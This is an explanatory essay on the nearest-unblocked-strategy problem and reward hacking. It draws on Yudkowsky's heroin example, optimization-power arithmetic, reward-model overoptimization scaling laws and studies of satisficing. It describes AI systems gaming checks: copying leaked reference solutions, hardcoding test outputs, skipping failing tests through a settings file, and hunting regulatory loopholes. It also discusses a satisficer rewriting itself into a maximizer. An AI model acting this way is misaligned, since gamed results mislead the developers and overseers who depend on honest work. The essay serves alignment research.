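# How hard an agent must search before it works around a prohibition

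## Why forbidding one strategy can produce a similar one

The nearest-unblocked-strategy problem is a difficulty in AI alignment, the field that tries to get AI systems to pursue what their designers intend. When designers forbid one way of reaching a goal but leave the goal unchanged, the system may choose another way that does much the same harm but falls just outside the wording of the rule. Eliezer Yudkowsky set out the argument in *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an entry in the online reference work Arbital. How serious the problem is depends largely on how hard the system searches for high-scoring options.

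### Agents, searches and proxies

In this literature, an agent is any system that chooses actions to bring about an outcome, such as a chess program, a cleaning robot, or a language model that writes and runs code. An agent can find these actions through search, which is any process that generates options and keeps the ones that score well. A chess program searches while it plays, by looking ahead through possible moves. Search can also happen during training. In reinforcement learning, an algorithm lets a model try many behaviours and strengthens those that earned a high reward, so the finished model may do something clever without looking ahead.

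The score is nearly always a proxy objective, a stand-in for something harder to measure. Developers who want helpful conversation collect user ratings, and those who want working code count passed tests (Rogero, 2026, *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*). They choose these proxies because they usually rise and fall with the real aim. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, holds that this connection tends to break once someone optimizes the measure. A search guided only by the score cannot distinguish strategies that achieve the aim from those that raise the score without achieving it.

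A system is reward hacking when it scores well on the proxy in a way its designers did not intend. In an early case that Rogero retells, a boat in a racing game sped in circles collecting power-ups instead of completing the course. Coding agents now do it by copying answers. According to *Maco-RL* (2026), a report on training agents by reinforcement learning, models found reference solutions that the developers had left exposed in the training environment. In one early run, models did this in 12.33% of all attempts on one set of programming tasks, and in 42.84% of the attempts that earned any reward.

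A developer who sees an agent take a bad action will usually forbid that action. Such a prohibition is a patch, and Yudkowsky's argument is about what happens after the developer adds it.

### The argument

Suppose a decision criterion ranks some option X highest, and the designers add a penalty P that they think excludes everything of X's kind. Yudkowsky argues on Arbital that the best remaining option may be X′, the option most similar to X that does not trigger P. The penalty lowers X's score but does not change the features that made X rank highest, and the options most similar to X probably share those features.

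In a hypothetical example, an AI that maximizes a measure of human happiness gives "administer heroin" a score of 90, "administer cocaine" 88 and "tell jokes" 30. The designers subtract 100 from anything that counts as administering heroin. Heroin's score falls to −10, so the AI chooses cocaine, which scores only two points below heroin's original score and far above jokes.

Yudkowsky's own example follows the same pattern over many rounds. He assumes that programmers have managed to give an AI the goal of human happiness, that they can see its plans before it acts, and that it lets them edit its goal. At first the AI organizes files, tells funny jokes and helps landladies take out the garbage. This encourages the programmers to add computing power. The AI comes to understand the world better, becomes able to conceive of administering heroin, and starts planning to do it. The programmers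 add a penalty of 100 units for administering heroin. The AI gets slightly smarter and plans to use cocaine. The programmers penalize every drug on the legal schedule, but the AI gets smarter again and considers researching a new drug that is not on any list.

The programmers then write a category broad enough to cover the AI forcibly giving anyone any psychoactive drug. The AI plans to build a separate machine to do it. When they patch that, it plans to pay humans to do it, and after the next patch it plans an advertising campaign to persuade people to take heroin voluntarily. After one more patch, the AI goes back to the garbage. All seems well until it is so capable that nobody can edit it against its will. Then it notices that it could alter human brains to produce extreme levels of their own opiates, which involves no drug and no persuasion.

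In most of these rounds, the AI arrives at the bad plan after it begins considering more options. The exceptions are the machine, the paid humans and the advertising campaign, where the AI only recalculates after a patch. Yudkowsky's general statement focuses on the cases where the options expand. On round *i*, the AI has preferences *U*ᵢ, and the humans dislike the best attainable option under them, *X*ᵢ. They add a penalty *P*ᵢ, which gives new preferences *U*ᵢ₊₁, and the AI settles on something that looks acceptable. Then its options expand, and the best option under *U*ᵢ₊₁ becomes *X*ᵢ₊₁, which is very similar to *X*ᵢ but has the smallest adjustment that gets it past *P*ᵢ.

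Good behaviour after a patch is weak evidence that the patch will keep working, because it shows only that the patch covers what the AI can think of today. Yudkowsky therefore worries that developers have a strong incentive to stop the current system from visibly misbehaving, and that a method that does this may fail after a large gain in capability.

### When the argument applies

The first of Yudkowsky's three preconditions is that the agent chooses actions for their consequences, or runs some other search in which a blocked option has substitutes. If the forbidden strategy leads to the goal, a similar one may lead there too, and the agent picks it for the same reason. A program that recites a fixed script doesn't look for substitutes, so if someone deletes a line, it simply recites the rest.

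The domain must also be rich, meaning that the options around X are too many and too interconnected for anyone to be sure they have described them all. Tic-tac-toe is not rich. If an agent's preferences count against playing in the centre, its designers can check all nine squares and confirm that no square outside their definition of "centre" has the same strategic value. Nobody can check all the chemicals and tricks that would have roughly the effect of heroin.

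The last condition is that the agent lacks an exact account of what its designers value, and chess shows why this matters. Chess is rich, in that human players cannot identify the winning moves with certainty. Yet nobody has to write endless patches telling a chess program which positions to avoid, because the rules define exactly which final positions are wins, and the program has that definition. The definition helps only if the program actually uses it to choose its moves. Yudkowsky describes a very early, weak chess program that kept throwing its queen onto the right edge of the board for strange reasons. If that were forbidden, the program might well throw its queen onto the left edge for the same reasons.

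This third condition is the most important philosophically. Arbital gives the example of "poisonous", a single word for a set of molecules with a very complicated boundary. Human thinking compresses that boundary into a single scale, so an instruction like "do this, only without the weird bad versions" feels simple. If an agent's concept of "bad" covered everything that is in fact bad, that one instruction would be enough, without patches. Yudkowsky expects that people cannot convey such a concept with a few prohibitions or a set of labelled examples. He would rather have an AI choose from a conservative list of approved strategies than from all conceivable strategies minus a blacklist.

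### Evidence from laws and from a wargame

People sometimes behave as the argument predicts. When a government outlaws a profitable strategy, the people who used it very often switch to a similar one that is barely legal, provided they expect no punishment for obeying the letter of the law. Yudkowsky gives this example but warns that law-abiding humans are poor analogies for mathematical algorithms.

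In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) collected 32 real regulations in which people had found loopholes that authorities later closed, such as the United States securities rule on trading plans for company insiders. They removed the amendments, rebuilt the older rules as simulated environments, and trained a language model by reinforcement learning to get good outcomes under them. They did not instruct the model to look for loopholes. Whenever a strategy succeeded as an exploit, the system added a patch against it to the next prompt. A strategy that broke a patch received no reward, and one that beat the best score so far received extra reward. On average, the strategies matched 61.25% of the amendments that authorities had actually made. The patching did not settle down, because each new patch redirected the search toward subtler loopholes.

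This is close to a laboratory version of the heroin story, but the set-up favours the result. The model was rewarded specifically for raising the score while obeying every patch. The loopholes are also publicly documented historical cases, and some may have appeared in the text the model was trained on before the experiment. The team added 40 environments with planted loopholes to test whether the behaviour extends beyond the historical cases. Many of the historical loopholes also took little adaptation to find, since strategies sampled from the untrained model in a single pass, with no feedback from patches, already matched 53.75% of them.

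A much older case is Eurisko, a program Douglas Lenat wrote at Stanford University. In 1981 it won a tournament of Traveller TCS, a wargame in which players design fleets under a thick rulebook and the designs decide most battles. *EURISKO* (1983) describes how the program varied its fleets, fought simulated battles between them and drew design rules from the winners, over 1,300 hours of computing. Lenat weeded the results every morning and gave himself about 60% of the credit and the program 40%. Many of the program's discoveries were loopholes. For example, a hit on a ship's crew cut their number to the next lower power of ten, so Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 crew and put 101 aboard. The first such hit left 100, which was still enough to run the ship.

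Alignment writers have cited Eurisko as a program that found a nearby unblocked strategy after the tournament's organizers changed the rules. *Theory Formation by Heuristic Search* (Lenat, 1983) contains the best support for this. The rules made each fleet hold back some tonnage as fuel tenders. Eurisko's fleet used warships as tenders, so that damaged ships at the front could trade places with fresh ones from the rear. For 1982 the organizers made the exchange slower. Lenat writes that the changes introduced more loopholes than they eliminated, and that one new loophole involved a ship that, when damaged, fired on itself and sank so that it wouldn't reduce the whole fleet's agility. This resembles a workaround for the slower exchange, since both tactics keep damaged ships from burdening the battle line.

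The rest of the record fits less well, because the 1982 fleet was hardly a near copy of the 1981 fleet. Lenat reports that most of the 1981 ships were slow and heavily armoured, while most of the 1982 ships were very fast and had no armour. Besides banning things, the organizers had made other changes, such as making large weapons much cheaper, so the whole ranking of designs may have shifted. The program did carry over general advice it had worked out about the game, such as going for nearly extreme values.

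Eurisko is therefore good evidence that loopholes recur after patches, but rather poor evidence that the next loophole will resemble the last. I think the argument still holds, because the harm comes from the next option being a loophole at all. A very different loophole could even be worse for the designers, who would be watching for one like the last.

### Learning the rule behind the patches

A patch forbids one specific behaviour, but the designers usually want to rule out something broader. In *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches*, the alignment researcher Stuart Armstrong asked whether an agent could work out that broader aim itself. His example is a cleaning robot that rushes its job and knocks over a white vase. The owners forbid breaking white vases, and it breaks a blue one. They forbid breaking blue vases, then red ones, then mauve-turquoise ones. Armstrong proposes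 that the robot treat these patches as examples and infer what general behaviour the owners want to rule out. He notes that even the first patch requires some generalising, since the robot must apply "white vases" to vases in every location and every kind of lighting.

Engineers already generalize in this way when they repair tests for AI systems. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) describes a programming task on which three models fetched the same reference solution from different online repositories. Instead of taking the white-vase approach and blocking each address, the engineers cut off all external network access, and no later attempt retrieved the solution. But external network access has a sharp boundary that engineers can enforce from outside the agent, and neither is true of most things people care about.

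In a harder case, Armstrong would like the agent to infer "Don't imprison small children" from patches such as "Don't vacuum the cat" and "Don't use bleach on paintings". He asks whether any set of examples is deep enough for that, and whether the agent might instead learn "Manipulate the human". The second worry is plausible because every patch exists because a human objected to something. The rule "avoid whatever makes the human object" therefore fits the examples as well as any moral rule does, and an agent can satisfy it by controlling the human.

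Commenters under Armstrong's post disagreed about how likely this is. One pointed out that neural networks tend to learn simple functions before complicated ones, and "don't break vases" is simpler than a list of colours. Another replied that this helps only when the unwanted rule is the more complicated one. If people give reward by pressing a button, "reward comes from the button" may be the simplest hypothesis that fits everything the agent has seen. Armstrong later commented that he no longer really agreed with the post.

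The agent also has to use what it infers when it chooses an action. A robot that works out exactly what its owners meant will still break the blue vase if it ranks its plans by cleaning speed minus the literal penalties.

### Christiano's reply, and the question of the maximum

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who has worked on training AI systems from human approval, commented beneath Yudkowsky's page on Arbital. He found the argument basically sensible and read it as a case against designs in which an AI pursues an explicit, directly defined goal. Maximizing a goal while ruling out some bad solutions with an ad hoc penalty "looks totally doomed" to him, so he doubted that anyone would build such a system. He thought a design with this problem was probably unworkable for many other reasons too, and he expected reasonable people to be working on something better. He was not sure that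 he and Yudkowsky disagreed about anything.

Yudkowsky suggested that he and Christiano might disagree about whether the advanced agents that matter will "be consequentialists or take the maximum of anything over a rich space". Yudkowsky thought they would. He guessed that Christiano would say no because agents trained on approval don't do this, but he bet that they would turn out to do it at some point once somebody specified the architecture in more detail. He also said he would edit the page to say that the problem emerges from consequentialism or bounded maximizing on a rich domain where nobody can hardcode the values precisely.

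Taking the maximum is one end of a scale of search strength, and the made-up scores for heroin, cocaine and jokes show why an agent's position on that scale matters. With heroin penalized, an agent that takes the maximum always chooses cocaine. An agent that picks from the things a helpful person might do on an ordinary morning will almost never choose it. The prohibition and the designers' account of what they value have the same gap in both cases, and only the strength of the search differs. If Christiano is right about workable designs, a gap in a rule may stay harmless for a long time, whereas if Yudkowsky is right, the agent eventually finds it. Real systems fall somewhere between the two agents, which leaves the question of how much search it takes before a workaround becomes likely.

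## How much search makes a workaround reliable

Before he wrote about patches on Arbital, Yudkowsky had proposed a way to measure how hard a system searches. His blog post *Measuring Optimization Power* starts with a collection of possible outcomes and the order in which the system prefers them. Take the outcome that the system actually achieved, count all the outcomes that rank at least as high, and divide by the total. This gives the chance that a random draw would have turned out equally well. Applied to an agent's options and put on a logarithmic scale, it gives optimization strength in bits:

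strength = log₂(1/*s*)

Here *s* is the share of the base distribution that scores at least as well as the option the agent chose. If *s* is 1/1,024, the strength is 10 bits, and each further bit halves *s*.

The number of bits means little until someone specifies the base distribution, which is the mix of options that would come up with no selection for score. A decent email represents an enormous amount of optimization compared with random strings of letters, but possibly none compared with what a trained language model writes on its first try. *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, which reviews Yudkowsky's measure and some rivals, assumes a default distribution over outcomes, which can represent what one would expect if the agent did nothing or took some default action. For workarounds, a natural base is the behaviour of a human or a pretrained model, because designers know roughly what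 that looks like and want to know how far search will move the agent away from it.

### What the number leaves out

A system can be very capable and search very little. A strong model that gives the first answer it generates has applied almost no optimization relative to its own distribution, even though that answer may be better than the best of a thousand answers from a weak model.

The number also doesn't measure how much work the search took. The discussion of *Measuring Optimization Power* uses the example of checkers, which a program can now play provably correctly from the starting position. Perfect play still requires optimization power, even though the program runs a deterministic solution, because it is a tiny share of all possible play, however little work the program does. The example suggests that "impressiveness" needs a more complicated definition than optimization power, a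 conclusion also drawn in that discussion. Similarly, a workaround does the same damage whether it took a second or a month to find.

Search strength is also separate from the goal. An agent that puts 15 bits into writing correct code searches as hard as one that puts 15 bits into passing the tests by any means, but the two agents rank different kinds of options highest.

### Four places where search happens

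Search can happen during training, as in reinforcement learning. After training, an operator can draw many answers from the model and use the one with the highest score, which is called best-of-*n* sampling. A model can also plan within a single run by writing out ideas and discarding most of them before it acts. People can also run the same agent on the same task repeatedly until one run passes.

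Repeated runs can produce workarounds even when nobody selects among them. If a company runs an agent a million times and each run has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a workaround, it should expect about a hundred. The search strength is zero bits because no run searched for anything, and the chance per run is unchanged. This matters most when a single workaround is enough to cause the harm.

### A worked example

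The numbers in this example are made up, and the results are plain arithmetic rather than findings from any study. Suppose that workarounds make up a share *p* = 1/10,000 of the base distribution, and that every workaround scores higher than every permitted option. A system draws *n* options independently and takes the best. It ends up with a workaround whenever the draw contains at least one, and the probability of that is

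1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

The best of *n* options is typically in about the top 1/*n* of the distribution, so its strength is roughly log₂ *n* bits. The last column gives the results after the designers add a patch that removes 90% of the workarounds.

| Options drawn | Strength, in bits | Chance of a workaround | Chance after the patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6.6 | 1% | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 10.0 | 10% | 1% |
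| 10,000 | 13.3 | 63% | 10% |
| 46,000 | 15.5 | 99% | 37% |
| 460,000 | 18.8 | over 99.9% | 99% |

The chance of a workaround rises gradually, from 1% to 99% over almost nine doublings of *n*. Designers who sampled at every scale in that range would notice the problem before workarounds became reliable.

The patch multiplies the required *n* by ten, which adds 3.3 bits. A second patch that removes 90% of the remaining workarounds adds another 3.3 bits. Patches help in this model, but an agent can offset each one by drawing ten times as many options.

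Search at different stages also adds up. If training has already raised the frequency of workarounds from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100, the best of only 100 samples is a workaround 63% of the time. Training and sampling each supplied half of the 13.3 bits.

### When the example breaks down

The example assumes that workarounds score higher than all other options, which is often false. If some permitted options score exactly as well and are nine times as common, the system ends up with a workaround one time in ten, however large *n* becomes. If a few permitted options score higher than every workaround, enough search will find those instead, and the risk falls again. A chess program with an exact definition of winning is in this position, so searching harder only makes it better at chess.

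The formula also treats *p* as fixed, although a different generator may propose workarounds much more often. In the experiment by Liu and colleagues on old regulations, an untrained model's first-pass strategies already matched more than half of the historical loopholes. *Countdown-Code* (2026) shows that a few examples of reward hacking can change the generator. In its experiments, most off-the-shelf models did not learn to cheat during reinforcement learning, even though the proxy reward allowed it. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on about 15,600 examples, of which 1.2% (fewer than 200) demonstrated reward hacking. The models still began reinforcement learning with hacking rates near zero, but two of them, Qwen2.5-7B Instruct and Qwen3-8B, reached peaks of 80–90%. Llama3.1-8B stayed near zero after seeing the same examples, so the effect depends heavily on the model. In the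 worked example, a generator that makes workarounds a hundred times as common reduces the required search by 6.6 bits, twice the amount the patch added.

Finally, a rule might exclude the whole class of workarounds. Then *p* is zero, and no amount of sampling will find one. Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, did this for one kind of cheating. They gave models descriptions of eastbound and westbound toy trains and asked for a general rule that separates them, such as "a train is eastbound if it carries a red car". A simple verifier (a program that checks answers) tests only whether the rule labels each train correctly, so a model can pass by listing the eastbound trains by name.

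The team trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter model for about 500 steps each. One was rewarded by the simple verifier and the other by a stricter verifier, which renames all the trains and cars and checks that the rule still works. With the simple verifier, the reward began to diverge from true performance around step 250, and the gap reached about 3.5 points on a 10-point scale. With the stricter one, the gap stayed near zero throughout.

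The stricter verifier also covers disguised versions of the trick. In one answer, GPT-5 wrote what looked like a general rule but named particular cars. A patch against bare lists of trains would have missed this, but renaming catches it. However, most kinds of harm lack the clear boundary that reliance on names and external network access have.

### Sudden failures as agents grow stronger

In the worked example, risk rises gradually, but in some early experiments with trained agents it jumped suddenly. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, built nine proxy rewards across four simulated settings: highway traffic, COVID restrictions, insulin dosing and the Atari game Riverraid. They trained agents on each proxy and scored them on the true objective. They also varied optimization power, their term for the range of policies an agent can effectively search.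 They said it depends on model size, training steps, and how finely the agent can act and observe. That definition mixes search with capability, so there is no good way to convert their results into bits.

The main comparison varied the agents' number of parameters by two to four orders of magnitude. With five of the nine proxies, the true reward fell as the agents got larger. In four of those cases, the fall coincided with a sudden change in behaviour, which Pan and colleagues call a phase transition.

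One clear example is a highway on-ramp. The designers want short commutes, but the proxy rewards a high average speed. Small models let the cars they control merge, which slows the other traffic slightly. Larger models stop those cars on the ramp. The average speed rises because the many cars already on the highway don't have to brake for merging cars, but the people on the ramp wait indefinitely.

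A jump like this is expected when an agent picks the highest-scoring plan. A small improvement in the agent's ability to carry out "never merge" can make that plan score slightly higher than "merge politely", and the agent then switches from merging to blocking the ramp. In the worked example, the designers could watch the risk climb from 1% to 10%, but here they may see no gradual rise before the switch.

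The highway case is also the least surprising, because it is the only setting tested in which the proxy and the true reward were negatively correlated. In most of the other cases the correlation was positive, and the true reward sometimes fell anyway. A proxy that tracks the goal well in ordinary behaviour is therefore weak protection when an agent searches harder. But four of the nine proxies did not cause the true reward to fall. In Riverraid, one proxy rewarded the plane for surviving as long as possible while shooting as little as possible. Larger models flew better and survived longer, and their true game scores also rose.

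### Smooth decline in language models

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, found a much smoother pattern in language models. They studied reward models, which learn to predict which of two answers a person would prefer and which developers use as a proxy for human judgement. Because human labels are expensive, they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people to label 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on most of these labels. They then used either best-of-*n* sampling or reinforcement learning to search for answers that a proxy scored highly, and checked how the gold model scored those answers.

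They measured the amount of search by KL divergence, which describes how far one probability distribution has moved from another. For best-of-*n* sampling it is

KL = ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*

This is in nats, each of which is about 1.44 bits. With *d* as the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score *R* followed these two curves:

best-of-*n*: *R* = *d*(*α* − *βd*)

reinforcement learning: *R* = *d*(*α* − *β* ln *d*)

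The constant *α* reflects how much search helps at first, and *β* reflects how quickly the help wears off. Both curves rise to a peak and then fall, without any jumps. For best-of-*n*, the peak is at *d* = *α*/2*β*, and the gain disappears by *d* = *α*/*β*, where the KL divergence is four times as large as at the peak. For reinforcement learning, the gain disappears at about 7.4 times the KL divergence at the peak. The team chose the best-of-*n* formula using data up to *n* = 1,000, and the formula then correctly predicted results up to *n* = 60,000.

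Gao and colleagues also explain why the gold score falls instead of levelling off. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus random noise, and the gold score and the noise follow bell curves of equal width. Then half of any gain in the proxy score is real, and more search never makes the answers worse. A decline requires some other problem among the top-ranked answers. Gao and colleagues mostly attribute it to answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. For example, a proxy may have learned that longer answers are better, because that was true throughout its training data, and then give high scores to absurdly long ones. These answers correspond to the workarounds in the worked example.

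Reinforcement learning needs far more KL divergence than best-of-*n* for the same gain. Some changes to a model increase the KL divergence without affecting the score, while a small, well-aimed change can affect the score a lot. The paper therefore warns against using KL divergence to compare methods. Yudkowsky's bits avoid this problem in principle, since they count only movement up the ranking. But it takes about a million samples from the base distribution to see an option that makes up a millionth of it, so nobody can count the bits directly once the search is strong.

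The experiments also support treating capability and strength separately. A policy model with 6 billion parameters started with better answers than one with 1.2 billion, but the gold scores of both peaked at almost the same KL divergence, so size alone did not make the model exploit the proxy more. Gao and colleagues tested only these two sizes, though, and they caution that their models were too weak to manipulate the proxy deliberately. They expect that their curves may break down for models that can.

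The curves have held up fairly well so far. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning curve also fits methods that learn from preferences without a separate reward model. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the set-up with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and up to 8,192 samples per prompt. In their theory, the amount of search a proxy can take before it starts to mislead, measured as KL divergence, grows with the logarithm of *M*, the number of human comparisons behind the proxy. Ten times as much feedback therefore allows 3.3 more bits of search, the same gain as the patch gave in the worked example.

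As *M* increased from 600 to 300,000 in the experiments, the best achievable gold score grew roughly with √(log *M*). For the smallest proxy, growth with log *M* fitted about equally well, but growth in direct proportion to *M* fitted badly. The theory assumes that answer quality follows a bell curve, and the experiments selected or reweighted existing answers instead of training a policy. Still, if the theory is even roughly right, developers who rely on more feedback to keep up with stronger search will have to increase feedback in proportion to sampling.

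### Hacking during training

More recent studies measure reward hacking directly by counting cheating answers. Most involve loopholes that nobody had explicitly forbidden, so they are better evidence of how search finds a loophole than of how an agent responds to a rule.

The largest set of runs, 325, comes from *SimHack*, in which Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) trained Qwen3 models with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters on programming problems. In some runs the model could write its own test function and pass that instead of the real tests. In others it could see example tests and hardcode the expected outputs. They defined the onset of hacking as the first training step at which at least half of the attempts were hacks.

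The runs included over 19.3 million attempts in more than 75,000 steps, or roughly 257 attempts per step. At that rate, a hack that makes up 1 in 10,000 attempts would appear about once every 39 steps. Each success makes the next one more likely. For the hack to grow from 1 in 10,000 attempts to half of them, its odds must double about 13.3 times. For the first six or so doublings, it stays below 1% of attempts, and a developer who reads a few dozen outputs will probably miss it. This model is cruder than the paper's own, but it shows how a hack that grows steadily can seem to appear suddenly.

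As the worked example suggests, more attempts per problem could make the onset come earlier. But the initial rate of hacking did not determine when the onset came, and a model that hacked more at the start sometimes took longer to reach it. This complicates the earlier finding that the initial frequency is informative, for which Deng and colleagues cite Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026). Both papers describe hacking as partly a matter of training dynamics. In the runs with visible example tests, ordinary wrong code that happened to pass those tests was fairly common at first and clear hardcoding was much rarer, but hardcoding eventually took over.

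The order of the problems also mattered. When the easy problems came first, hacking took over earlier than under many other orderings. Deng and colleagues suggest that this leaves the hard problems for late in training, where correct solutions are rare and offer little competition to hacks. The worked example's first assumption applies here, since a workaround gains most where no permitted option scores as well. With the same problems and loophole, four other orderings that the team picked using a simulator delayed the onset of hacking by 96.6% on average.

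Making a loophole harder to reach seems to delay hacking but not prevent it. In an experiment in *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025), the prompt leaked the answer, and some versions disguised the leak as a calculation, so that 12 became 3×3+3. The model took longer to earn the reward when the calculation had more steps, but its reward ended up close to the maximum in every version. A patch that removes some of the easy routes should have roughly the same effect.

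### Hacking and longer reasoning

If a model can search within a run, more reasoning should produce more workarounds. Helff and colleagues found this with GPT-5-mini on their train problems. In 1,000 tasks, it gave no shortcut answers with low reasoning effort, 32 with medium effort, and 84 with high effort (their detailed table adds up to 83). About 70% of the shortcuts at high effort came from the hardest quarter of the tasks.

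Extra reasoning increased genuine solutions as well as shortcuts. On the hardest tasks, GPT-5-mini found a genuine rule 8% of the time at low effort and 44% at high effort. The larger GPT-5 found one 50% of the time and gave only 4 shortcuts over the whole set, while the smaller GPT-5-nano gave 368. More effort from the same model led to more shortcuts, but a more capable model took fewer, probably because it could find the real rule more often.

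Other results on reasoning are mixed. *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025) added a reward bonus for any answer containing the word "absolutely" to test whether models that reason before answering hack more than models that answer directly. It concluded that both kinds still have a serious problem with reward hacking. *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) examined internal signals in models partly trained to hack. Step-by-step reasoning strengthened the signals associated with hacking in Llama and Falcon models, but the effect was weaker or even reversed in Qwen models. This result is hard to compare with a count of shortcuts because it measures internal signals rather than actions.

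*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) does report a sharp threshold. It gave agents tasks made up of chains of steps. Exploit rates were low for chains of one or two steps, rose moderately up to four, jumped at five and then levelled off. The paper attributes the jump to agents no longer checking their own work at five steps. If that is right, the threshold comes from the structure of the tasks, and giving agents a way to check longer chains would move it. The rise was much steeper for models whose main training after pretraining was extended reinforcement learning, such as o3. Exploit rates for others, such as Claude Sonnet 4.5, stayed near zero.

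Thresholds still appear in 2026, but they vary by model, task and training run, and no study has found a number of bits above which workarounds become reliable in general. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, wrote in 2026 that reducing reward hacking in reinforcement learning becomes harder as models advance. That is a developer's judgement, not a measurement, but it is consistent with search and generators improving together while each patch delays workarounds only by a fixed amount.

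Developers may be able to predict the threshold for a particular training run. Deng and colleagues fitted their simulator to ten runs of the smaller Qwen model and used it to predict when the larger one would start hacking. Its prediction of the typical onset was off by about 11%, compared with about 24% for an estimate from five real runs of the larger model. But the simulator is fitted to runs in which a detector has labelled every attempt as a hack or not. A designer who has just patched one workaround has no such detector for the next one and may not know what it will look like.

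## Satisficing: stopping at good enough

If more search makes workarounds more likely, one remedy is to have the agent stop once it has something good enough. Herbert Simon, an economist who studied how people really make decisions, called this satisficing in the 1950s. Someone selling a house, for example, usually decides on an acceptable price and takes the first offer that reaches it, rather than trying to work out the best offer the market could produce.

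Writers on AI now use "satisficing" for at least three rules. Two of them involve expected utility, the average score of a plan's possible results, weighted by how likely each result is.

- A first-found satisficer looks at options one at a time and takes the first whose score reaches a threshold. This is Simon's version.
- A zero-one agent gets a utility of 1 if it reaches its goal and 0 if it doesn't, and it picks the plan with the highest expected utility.
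- An expected-utility satisficer accepts any plan whose expected utility reaches a threshold, such as 0.95.

### Painting one car pink

Arbital's *Mild optimization* explains why capping an agent's score doesn't make it stop. Suppose an AI gets a utility of 1 if at least one car is pink and 0 otherwise. A second pink car adds nothing to its score. But the AI can never be certain that the first car is pink, so it prefers a plan with a 0.9999 chance of success to one with a 0.999 chance. If converting all reachable matter into pink cars makes it even slightly more likely that at least one car is pink, the AI prefers that plan to all others. It is still a maximizer, because the probability can always go a little higher.

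An expected-utility satisficer with a threshold of 0.95 can paint the car and stop, but the rule doesn't require it to. It can also convert all the matter, because a plan with a 0.99999999 chance of success meets the threshold too.

The rule also permits waste. Arbital's *Other-izing* considers a plan X with an expected utility of 0.98 and a plan Y with an expected utility of 0. With a threshold of 0.95, the agent may choose randomly between them as long as it follows Y no more than about 3% of the time. In the car example, a utility of 0 means only that no car ends up pink, so Y could be doing nothing or it could be something terrible.

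### A threshold and a prohibition

Suppose a coding agent must make a program pass at least 95 of its 100 tests without editing the test files. An honest repair would pass 97. The agent could also work around the rule by changing a settings file so that the failing tests never run. It would then report a perfect result without having edited a test file.

A zero-one agent compares the chances of reaching 95. The repair might fall short one time in fifty, because some tests give different results from run to run. The workaround almost never falls short, so the agent picks it, as a maximizer would. An expected-utility satisficer with a threshold of 0.95 could pick either. A first-found satisficer takes whichever it finds first. If it finds the repair first, it stops and never considers the settings file.

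The worked example from the previous section, with the same invented share of workarounds (*p* = 1/10,000), shows how likely each outcome is. Let *g* be the share of options that are permitted and reach the threshold. If every workaround reaches it too, the chance that the first acceptable option is a workaround is

*p*/(*p* + *g*)

The last column again shows the effect of a patch that removes 90% of the workarounds.

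| Permitted options that reach the threshold | Options examined, on average | Chance of a workaround | Chance after the patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 99 | 1% | 0.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 909 | 9% | 1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 5,000 | 50% | 9% |
| none | 10,000 | 100% | 100% |

The agent follows the same rule in every row, and only the threshold changes. With an easy threshold, it nearly always finishes honestly. When no permitted option is good enough, it keeps looking until it finds a workaround. In the bottom row, only one option in 10,000 is acceptable, so the satisficer needs at least 13.3 bits of search, which is how much an agent applies when it takes the best of 10,000 options.

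A patch stays useful against a first-found satisficer while permitted options still reach the threshold, because this agent, unlike one that takes the best of many options, has no reason to draw more. In the bottom row, though, the patch only lengthens the average search from 10,000 options to 100,000. Limiting effort would help more there. If the agent gives up after 100 options and reports failure, it finds a workaround only about 1% of the time, even without the patch.

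The formula assumes that options come up in random order, which is unlikely in practice. An agent may think of changing one line in a settings file long before it finds a subtle bug, particularly if it tries easy ideas first. It could then take that workaround even with a low threshold. An agent that starts with what a careful programmer would try is less likely to do this. A satisficer's safety therefore depends largely on how high its threshold is and where its search begins.

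### Whether a satisficer stays a satisficer

A satisficer might also turn into something else. Armstrong (2011), in *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, considers an expected-utility satisficer that can rewrite its own code. It wants nine paperclips in expectation, so it is content once it is 90% sure that it has built ten. With *U* as the number of paperclips, Armstrong's argument rests on this inequality:

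E(*U*, if a maximizer of *U* exists) ≥ E(*U*, if a satisficer of *U* exists)

A maximizer always makes the decision with the highest expected utility, while a satisficer sometimes doesn't. A satisficer may know a complicated strategy that would reach its threshold of nine paperclips. It could instead turn itself into a maximizer, which would carry out that strategy or a better one. If rewriting itself is simpler than the strategy, this is the easier way to reach the threshold. Armstrong allows an exception for cases where other agents punish maximizers specifically.

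Several commenters objected that a satisficer already above its threshold has no reason to change. They are right that Armstrong's inequality shows only that becoming a maximizer is acceptable, but one commenter gave a case where it is necessary. Sally the satisficer, who also wants nine paperclips in expectation, enters a game show that starts with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets eight paperclips. If she wins, she can take nine, or turn them down and get ten. Sally knows that she would accept the nine, because nine is enough for her, so her expected total is 8.5. A maximizer would turn down the nine and so expect nine overall, which means Sally can reach her threshold only by becoming a maximizer before the toss.

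Sally's threshold is the highest expected total that any agent can get in the game. If she wanted only 8.5 paperclips, she could get them without rewriting herself. She also needs the rewrite because she makes each decision separately. An agent that settled its whole plan in advance could plan to turn down the nine paperclips. Armstrong took this to mean that such a satisficer would already behave like a maximizer in many situations. But it would do so only when its threshold equaled the highest expected total it could get. With a lower threshold, several plans would qualify and it could still choose among them.

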